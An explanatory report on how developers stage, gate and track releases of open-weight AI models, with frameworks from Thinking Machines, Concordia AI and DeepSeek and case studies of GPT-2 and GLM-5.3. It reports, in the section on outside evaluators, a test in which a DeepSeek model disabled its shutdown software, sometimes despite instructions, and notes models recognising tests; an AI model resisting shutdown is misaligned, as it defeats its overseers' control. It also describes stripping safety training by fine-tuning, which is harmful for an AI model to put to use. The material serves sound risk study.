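# Staged release, download tracking and sign-up requirements for open-weight AI models

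## What can a developer control before and after publishing a model's weights?

The public can download the weights of an open-weight AI model. Weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published models this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "open-weight" instead of the broader "open source", as such models are often called, because the developers mostly keep the training data and training code to themselves, and some, including Meta, attach stricter terms than open source software normally carries.

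Nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. A developer can still try to slow, narrow or monitor their spread by widening access in stages, requiring people to register before they download, and counting downloads while looking for signs of use. How much these controls can achieve depends on what a person can do with a copy and what the developer gives up by providing one.

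### What a download hands over

The alternative to a download is hosted access. The model stays on a provider's servers, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the weights.

Someone who holds the files can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour), merge it with another model or compress it. Each result is a derivative, which its maker can upload for others to download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that public repositories hold millions of models, a substantial share descended from a fairly small number of base releases. Much of this modification is ordinary engineering, such as adapting a model to medical notes or to a minority language. But fine-tuning can also remove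 a model's trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In 2026 a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", slang for a model whose refusals have been removed, returned more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

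Hardware limits who can run the largest models, though compressed versions need less of it. A quantised version stores each weight at lower numerical precision. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eleven Nvidia H100 chips for the 16-bit version and eight for the 8-bit one, which cost roughly $300,000 and $200,000 at early-2025 prices. A model with 8 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, ran on a personal computer. The developer doesn't control this barrier, because anyone can publish a quantised version and cloud companies rent out the chips.

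Most releases also involve a licence and a hosting platform. The licence sets the terms on which people may use the files. The start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling in July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Simon Willison noted on his weblog. Other developers, including those of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM, have chosen a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, stores the files and serves them to visitors. A separate company usually runs the platform, which typically handles sign-ups and counts downloads, so a developer often depends on another company for two of its three controls.

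### The range between closed and open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access to a model, where release had earlier been seen as a choice between keeping it secret and giving it away. The levels, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, are fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit and study the system, and the harder it is for the developer to control risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a seven-level version, which adds a level for fine-tuning through an API and separates models released with only their weights from those released with data and code as well.

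Staged release is a slightly odd entry on Solaiman's list because it is a move from one level to another, not a level itself. The seven-level version of the list leaves it out. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that a developer can combine with either hosted access or downloads.

The gradient of access is roughly smooth for outside researchers, because each level lets them investigate a bit more than the one before. The developer's control, however, drops sharply between API access and downloadable weights. A user who fine-tunes a model through an API can change its behaviour a good deal, but the weights stay on the provider's machines and the provider can still close the account.

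### The powers that end with each copy

Toh and Jain list what a host can do: monitor and rate-limit usage, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The table condenses their list slightly and compares these powers with what the developer can still do once a copy is on someone else's hardware.

| Power | Hosted access | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
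| Log and monitor use | The provider records requests by account and can flag unusual ones | No record reaches the developer |
| Limit the rate of use | The provider caps requests per user | The user's hardware is the only cap |
| Update safeguards | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version; users may keep the old one |
| Ban a user | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close; a legal claim under the licence may remain |
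| Investigate abuse | The provider can search its logs | The developer depends on evidence that others find |
| Withdraw the model | The provider switches it off | The platform can delist the files; existing copies still run |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. In August, it published gpt-oss-120b with open weights, so it could not roll back that model in the same way. At the time of the comparison, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face.

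According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, delisting a model is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones if anybody has saved or re-uploaded the files. Licences are weaker than they look because the owner has to pursue violations itself and, as Solaiman pointed out, can't fully monitor what people do with a downloaded model. They probably restrain companies with something to lose much more than they restrain anonymous users.

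A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies other people run, but if it also sells API access, it keeps every power over its API customers. If a cloud company runs the published model for its own clients, that company can log their use and ban them, even though the developer cannot. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats hosting platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining place for identity checks and usage monitoring. These measures only reach people who use a host, and anyone who wants privacy, for good reasons or bad, can avoid them by running the model locally.

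A fair comparison between open weights and hosting also accounts for hosting's limits. Customers can strip guardrails through fine-tuning APIs, thieves steal API keys, and a provider that sees every request may still have little idea what its customers are building. But hosting gives the provider a chance to notice misuse and respond. In 2026 Anthropic found people using its hosted model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the model had run on those users' own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to inspect.

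Casper and colleagues review three ways to share a model while keeping some control over it. Split deployment keeps part of the network on the developer's server, which slows the model down, and it is unclear how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which many smaller users don't have. Homomorphic encryption would let people run a model they cannot read, but existing tools handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest open-weight models have. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user can't run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues discuss them as possible steps towards one.

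### Why the order of decisions matters

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. They conclude that a developer should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from the weights, and should treat a given capability as dangerous at a lower level than it would for a hosted model. Ordinary users' lack of skill offers little protection, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download.

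Irreversibility alone is not a sufficient reason to delay a release. Waiting helps if testers might learn something that would change the decision, or if defenders use the time. It also prevents people from using the model in the meantime. Waiting achieves little if a comparable model is already available to download, which is why many developers and policymakers consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

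Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, applies this reasoning. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, tested them on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and found them comparable to existing open-weight models. Based on this and its other tests, it judged that publishing was unlikely to add material risk. A weakness of this argument is that each release can look acceptable compared with the one before while the total risk keeps growing, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises.

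Other developers' releases also limit what a company can achieve by withholding a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts leading open-weight models only several months behind leading closed models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them less than a year behind. If either estimate is about right, the main effect of withholding a frontier model's weights is to delay the open release of similar capabilities by months.

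### What publication is good for

Developers accept these losses because publishing weights allows uses that hosting doesn't. Researchers who study a model's internals often need the weights, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims. Organisations can fine-tune a model on their own data and run it on infrastructure they control, which gives them more control over hosting and costs, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). They also don't have to send sensitive records to a third party. Groups that can't afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can build on someone else's. Open weights also help security teams. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, and the company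 used open-weight models to help investigate, CBS News reported. The extent of the security benefit is disputed. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models broaden defensive capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he thought it at least as likely that they would make safeguards harder to develop. Developers also have commercial motives for publishing weights. Thinking Machines, for example, offers Inkling as a base for customers of Tinker, its fine-tuning service.

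### Three controls and four aims

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides before each one whether to proceed, wait or stop. Thinking Machines describes a path from API access for a limited group to monitored general availability and possibly, in the end, open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as another stage in between. During the hosted stages, the developer keeps all the powers in the table, and it starts to lose them when it publishes the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, starting with vetted security partners.

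A gated download requires visitors to create an account, fill in a form, accept terms, or get the developer's approval before they can access the files. Gating controls who first receives the files and records who they claim to be, but it doesn't make the files harder to copy. Solaiman judged it unreliable as a technical mechanism because recipients can share weights or credentials with people the developer never approved. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked soon after their gated release in 2023. Solaiman still thought gating was a useful barrier, but noted that the developer continues to decide who gets access, which preserves some of the concentration of power that advocates of openness object to.

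Download tracking starts with the hosting platform's count of requests for a model's files. A developer can add public evidence, such as derivatives on the same platform, incident reports, and watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a model's descendants. It can also watch for abuse of similar hosted models and guess that users of the downloaded ones are attempting the same things. All of this evidence is indirect, and Tse and colleagues say it doesn't close the gap in visibility.

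These controls can serve four different aims, and a control that does well on one may do nothing for another:

- Delay means that people get the weights later than they otherwise would. It is worth having if somebody uses the time, for instance to patch vulnerable software.
- Exclusion means that some people never get the weights at all. This is the most demanding aim, since a single re-upload can defeat it.
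- Observation means that the developer learns who has the model, how far it has spread or what people do with it. This prevents no harm directly, though it can change the next decision.
- Deterrence or attribution means that people hold back from misuse because they have given their names, or that investigators can trace a copy to somebody afterwards.

Staged release mainly delays access, and the developer can observe use well while the model is still hosted. It excludes people only until the final stage. A sign-up requirement is meant to provide exclusion and attribution, but its records cover only the people who signed up, not those who got the files from them. A download count provides only observation. These distinctions matter most when a control partly fails. If a gated model leaks after a week, exclusion has failed, but most people have still waited a week, and the developer has a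 list of the first recipients, one of whom may have leaked it.

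## How does a staged release work, and what decides the next stage?

The stages of a release are easier to describe than the point at which a developer should move from one to the next. Thinking Machines, which has given the fullest account of what each stage is for, proposes that at every step a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports. The evidence has to cover both the model and what the company calls the ecosystem, which mostly means the people who would have to defend against misuse. It should show whether they have had time to patch their systems and whether they have tools for catching attacks. If the evidence falls short, the developer can hold the model back until defences have improved.

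### The stages in order

The table lists six stages, roughly from least to most exposed. A developer can skip some of them or run two at once.

| Stage | Who gets in | What the developer can observe | What it can still revoke | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal and outside testing | Staff and invited testers | Test results | Testers' access | A few outsiders learn what the model can do |
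| Hosted access for defenders | Vetted security teams | Prompts and answers | Accounts, or the whole service | Someone misuses or steals a defender's account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted customers | Training data and later use | Accounts and customised models | Customers train the safeguards away |
| Weight access for researchers | Vetted researchers | Their work, if it happens on the developer's machines | Access to those machines, but no copy that has left them | A leak |
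| Monitored public access | Anyone with an account | Prompts and answers, by account | Accounts, or the whole service | Many more users try to get around the safeguards |
| Public weights | Anyone | Download counts and other public traces | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Unmonitored use and modified versions |

Thinking Machines tested Inkling itself and gave four outside organisations early access to do the same. Its staff tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested ordinary misuse, including cases where the model operates software tools. They tried harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, and paired them with similar but harmless ones, presumably so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. Scale AI looked for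 breaches of the company's rules for the model, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. These outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open-weight models, and no safeguards that were meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards. The company chose the testers itself, and its post gives their conclusions without the underlying scores.

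Defenders get hosted access early so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public. Anthropic says this closed model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Thinking Machines compares this kind of early access to responsible disclosure, where someone who finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time for a patch. The comparison is a bit loose, because a disclosed flaw usually has one vendor who can fix it, whereas nobody knows in advance how many flaws a model will find, and some of the organisations that need to patch won't be in the group. Admitting more defenders helps with that, but each new account could also be misused. The stage can't last very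 long either, because models improve quickly and what defenders learn from one goes out of date.

In hosted fine-tuning, customers supply the data and the training procedure, and the provider runs the training on its own servers. Thinking Machines gives two examples of fine-tuning for defence. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models into gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content according to a written policy. We can't learn much about this stage from the OpenAI example, since OpenAI already had the weights. Fine-tuning also makes more serious misuse possible, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, because a customer can train the model towards a harmful task as well as ask for help with it. Thinking Machines also has a commercial reason to include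 this stage, since it sells hosted fine-tuning.

Some safety research requires access to the weights. Researchers with that access discovered how shallow refusal training is, and they can measure what a model could do in a dangerous field if someone trained it to try. Thinking Machines wants vetted researchers to do such work before the public gets the weights. However, the findings it cites came from researchers studying open weights, so they don't show how much a small vetted group would find. The developer's control at this stage depends heavily on how it gives researchers access. If they work on its machines, or in a controlled setting like the one Z.AI arranged for GLM-5.3's security partners, it can keep the files from leaving. If it sends them the files, a leak can end the staged release early, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

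Once anyone can open an account, the provider sees a far wider range of requests than invited partners would send. It can spot kinds of misuse that the testers didn't think of and warn the people likely to face them. Thinking Machines also hopes to use this stage for the much harder task of assessing what misuse might appear when the controls are removed.

### Why misuse through an API is a poor guide to misuse of the weights

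People who plan serious harm have good reason to avoid a service that logs their prompts. Those who use it anyway run into filters and refusals, so the provider sees what they attempted but not what they could have done without the safeguards. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model for one task, connect it to any tool and run it as often as their hardware allows. A few months of monitoring also can't reveal techniques that people invent later.

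If a provider catches people getting dangerous help through an API, that is a strong reason not to publish the weights, which would give them at least as much help without any monitoring. A few months without detecting such misuse is only a weak reason to publish.

Tse and colleagues point out that asking a model questions and reading its answers gives only a lower bound on the worst it can do. Testers get closer to the worst case by modifying the model, as an attacker would, to bring out as much dangerous capability as they can. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability in larger models. If so, testing a model with its safeguards on becomes a worse guide to what the weights can do without them as models grow.

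In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model shortly before its planned launch. He said OpenAI needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, a little over three weeks later. It had extended the testing stage, but it released the weights publicly without a period of hosted access first.

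On the same day, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They had tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

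Thinking Machines' fine-tuning test of Inkling was narrower because it only measured what the model can already do once it stops refusing. Wallace and colleagues also trained for skill in the dangerous fields to estimate how capable a determined team could make the model. Their test comes closer to simulating the well-resourced attacker that Tse and colleagues want developers to assume. It still doesn't set an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, because an outside team may have more time, better data or methods that nobody had thought of when the test was run. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes any test result harder to interpret.

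Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training data, architecture, available tools or release method. Moving from an API to public weights changes the release method, so under this recommendation a developer shouldn't assume that safety results from the hosted stages also apply to the weights.

### The written decision rules

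Worst-case tests produce evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. Thinking Machines is frank about how far it is from a complete standard. Its list of open questions is:

- what a developer needs to know before it widens access
- how cautious it should be when the evidence is unclear
- which increases in what the model can do, or in how easily people can use it, should halt the release
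- how to tell whether defenders are ready.

The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions. Until then, it will rely almost entirely on its own judgement to decide what counts as "the most open option the evidence supports".

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI goes further and sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the published model and for versions outsiders might make from it, including ones without safeguards. The developer can then publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures. The developer might release in stages, admit only vetted researchers and auditors, gate the download, or offer an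 API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, which is an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable. The developer then suspends or postpones the release. If the developer discovers the problem only after publishing, it has to rely on measures taken by the rest of the ecosystem.

Tse and colleagues place a model in a zone by comparing society's capacity to absorb harm with where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it and what it can do at its worst. The same model could therefore be acceptable when cyber defences are strong and unacceptable when they are weak. This partly answers the question about readiness that Thinking Machines left open, but it offers no unit for measuring readiness. Another problem is that a published model is available everywhere at once, so the least prepared societies would seem to set the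 limit, and a developer may know very little about them.

The framework calls for one overall judgement rather than a pass mark for each factor. It assumes that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. That seems realistic, but it gives a developer in a hurry a lot of room to justify moving to the next stage.

The yellow zone's main measures, such as access for vetted researchers, no longer protect anything after the developer publishes the weights. A model therefore has to move from yellow to green before a staged release can reach its last stage. That could happen if outside defences improve or tests show that the risk is lower than the developer feared. Better safeguards are a less promising route, since outsiders can often undo current ones with a few steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data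 one of the most durable defences available, but a developer has to do that before training the model. They recommend reducing the risk until it is acceptable, but don't specify a test for when a yellow model has become green.

DeepSeek published a summary of its AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. It classifies models mainly by comparing them with other models, which is easier to apply than an overall judgement. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three levels, and the technology site IT之家 reports that DeepSeek must consider a staged release for models at the middle level.

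| Level | Capability in a given field of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer through controlled channels | Analyse the risk against red lines, mitigate it, get committee approval and consider staging |
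| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, record this internally and get committee approval |

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks of open weights, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. DeepSeek assesses a weight release separately from its web and API services, and it evaluates a model's capabilities, its tendencies and how well the mitigations work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, release a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

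DeepSeek distinguishes between models that can deceive people and models that are also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but less reassuring for published weights, because whoever fine-tunes the model can change its inclinations.

DeepSeek's service-layer guardrails, such as filters that run on its servers, aren't part of the weights. The company therefore tests every model it intends to publish with them turned off, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. IT之家 lists this test only under L2, so it is less clear what testing an L1 model must undergo. Turning off the guardrails leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Unless DeepSeek removes those too, its test is weaker than the ones OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran, and would underestimate what a skilled outsider could do with the weights.

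### One model on DeepSeek's scale

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model that scores 58 on a cyber test where the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the strongest hosted model scores 70 (all of these numbers are invented). In biology, the new model is well behind the best open-weight model. It is therefore L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biological risk, and presumably the stricter level governs the release. DeepSeek would test the model without its guardrails, analyse how close the remaining cyber risk comes to the red line, add mitigations and bring the case to its committee. The committee could approve publication, release the model to a limited group first, such as security companies, or wait.

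Suppose DeepSeek waits, and two months later another company publishes a model that scores 60. DeepSeek's unchanged model is now behind the strongest open-weight model, so it drops to L1 and no longer needs committee approval or the extra red-line analysis. This follows from the disputed argument about marginal risk, but it also lets the least cautious developer weaken the requirements for everyone who follows the same rule. DeepSeek's own releases have this effect too. If it publishes the model that scores 58, a later one that scores 57 is L1.

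The boundary with L3 moves as well. A model that scores 72 is L3 today, but becomes L2 if someone launches a hosted model next month that scores 80. DeepSeek would still have to analyse it against the red lines, which can stay fixed as other companies' models improve, so the policy isn't purely relative. The policy is weakest at L1, where a model may need only the ordinary assessment even if the stronger models already available are themselves dangerous. Tse and colleagues try to address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities should change the threshold.

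### Who judges, and who can check

DeepSeek judges its own models. Its AI Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some members will therefore come from teams with a stake in the launch. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary. When the company concludes that an L3 model has a sufficient safety margin, it only has to record this internally. 刘 remarks that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will enforce such rules strictly when safety and commercial interests conflict.

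The choice of comparison model matters just as much. The strongest open-weight model is easy to compare against, since anyone can download it and test it with its safeguards removed. Hosted frontier models are harder to compare against because they refuse many dangerous requests, so outsiders may underestimate them, and because developers restrict access to some of the strongest. The White House at one point barred foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and later allowed some users back, according to 星岛头条's *中国据报拟收紧AI模型管控 忧技术被用于网络战及生物武器* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't test Mythos would have to rely on published scores or compare its model with a weaker one. Using a weaker model would err on the side of caution by putting more of the developer's releases at L3, so a company that wants to publish has a reason to prefer the published scores.

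Outsiders can see more of DeepSeek's testing than they could a year earlier. In 2025 the company reportedly evaluated its models for serious risks without publishing the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). In 2026 it commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4 Pro model and agreed not to revise or veto the findings (Hoje Macau, *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação*, 2026). Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one, but warned that the improvements depend on safeguards that skilled malicious users can get around. The warning is the more relevant finding for deciding whether to publish weights. The report came out at the end of November, so the public could use it only to judge past releases. Tencent and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have recently used outside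 evaluators too. The group of developers and evaluators is still small, and Concordia evaluates one leading Chinese developer while writing risk frameworks with another.

Evaluators with no ties to the developer usually get less access. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 without funding, free computing or non-public access from the company (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*). In one set of tests, the model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and 2% of the time when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Because the group tested the hosted model through the public API, its results can't show what people could make from the weights.

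Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the skill and hardware can repeat the worst-case tests and check whether the developer put the model at the right level, though too late to affect that release. This might make developers more careful, because others could discover a bad assessment. Outsiders can't check a decision to hold a model back in the same way. Tse and colleagues want third-party audits before release for models that exceed the hosted frontier, and say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights. For models that only match the frontier, they ask for standardised tests and shared safety guidance.

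Governments may take some of these decisions away from developers. Tse and colleagues note that developers of openly licensed general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to run evaluations and adversarial tests and report serious incidents in the EU. In July 2026, 星岛头条 reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Chinese officials were planning stricter reviews before launch. If a review found sensitive technology in a model, the developer would have to delay its public release and limit access for certain users, including foreign companies. The officials were reportedly concerned about cyberwarfare and biological weapons, and about losing valuable technical secrets to foreign competitors. Reviewers could therefore hold back a model that is safe to publish if it contains a method for using computing power more efficiently.

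## What did the staged releases of GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 show?

OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Z.AI did the same with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Both companies cited the risk of misuse, and both eventually published the full weights. OpenAI released four models, from smallest to largest, over almost nine months. Z.AI released one large model, first as a hosted service and then, two weeks later, as a download.

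### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages and made it in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/500 as many as GLM-5.3. Given a sentence or two, it could produce a plausible news story, which was new at the time, but it often repeated itself or drifted off topic.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version and withheld the training data and training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

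| Date in 2019 | Weights published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Published a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger models with selected partners; published a set of outputs for detection research |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector and an updated report |

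In May OpenAI said it was weighing several factors before each step of the release, including how easily people could get coherent text out of the model, how soon others were likely to replicate it, and the evidence of real-world use. It also considered experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe, so it knew from early on that its monitoring would miss some uses.

The partners included four universities, and the most quoted results came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles written by GPT-2 to be credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later Cornell survey, credibility scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. It was judging marginal risk against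 its own 774-million model, published in August. Measured against the 355-million model, published in May, the increase was 0.84 points, more than four times as large.

To study misuse more directly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for each. The study showed that a motivated group could use the weights this way, but not whether any group wanted to or whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

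OpenAI first tried to detect GPT-2's text with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. On freely sampled text, its percentage accuracy fell from the high 80s for the smallest model to the mid-70s for the largest. A better detector, built by fine-tuning another language model, reached about 95% on the largest model's text. OpenAI warned that this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. At that rate, a platform that checked a million human-written posts could wrongly flag tens of thousands of them.

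Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and his model turned out to be weaker than the original. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University students, put a 1.5-billion-parameter replica online. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The public had a model of the same size as the full GPT-2, with broadly similar performance, about ten weeks before OpenAI published its own.

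OpenAI set out its conclusions in the November version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, whose lead author, Irene Solaiman, later proposed the gradient of release. It concluded that people found GPT-2's output convincing, that others could fine-tune the model for misuse, and that its output was difficult to detect. OpenAI had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but not carrying it out. It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat and that motivated groups could train a similar model themselves.

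The months of waiting produced a detector, a public set of outputs and several studies that might not otherwise have existed so soon. It is much less clear that the delay prevented any harm. By November the replica was already available, so withholding the original would have achieved little.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the weights would follow in about two weeks. It had built the model by giving its June model, GLM-5.2, more post-training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI deliberately added training tasks that rewarded finding security flaws, and that the surprise was how much better the model also became at exploiting them. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says the model's cyber capability developed faster than expected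 and calls it "emergent", which is a bit generous given that Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws.

Z.AI delayed only the release of the weights. Customers could use the model through its API and coding products from the start, with subscriptions from $18 a month. On the day of the launch, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected security partners had evaluated the model in controlled settings and that Z.AI planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed weight release on safety grounds before. Wagner saw it as a sign that Chinese risk management was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI had worked with Z.AI on a risk framework for open weights.

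Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring, like DeepSeek's server-side filters, don't come with the weights. Z.AI acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

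These are the cyber scores that Z.AI reported:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours / 6 hours, out of 869 | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

Baptista and Chen attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 that lacks its cyber safeguards and that only vetted organisations can use. The hours in the last row are adjusted for how fast each model generates text, so they are not ordinary clock time.

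GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym, which drew headlines, is the least informative of the three results. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by an Italian technology company, explains that CyberGym mostly measures whether a model can write an input that triggers a known bug, rather than find a new one. Scores also depend heavily on how much the model is told about the bug. In the original CyberGym paper, one older model succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.AI doesn't specify in its notes on test settings which level it used, and on 18 August GLM-5.3 was not yet on the benchmark maintainers' public leaderboard.

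ExploitBench comes closer to measuring the ability to attack. It uses 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and gives credit for each step towards taking control of the program. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score but still scored well below the two American models. The scores are still somewhat noisy, because models often earn credit through a different bug from the one the task intended.

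### The flaws that Z.AI reported

At launch Z.AI also opened a public ledger of security flaws that it and its partners had found. On 18 August noze counted 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Z.AI had publicly disclosed 53 of them, about 2%, and the other 2,383 were under embargo. Z.AI would have had to disclose almost 240 a day to finish before it published the weights ten days later.

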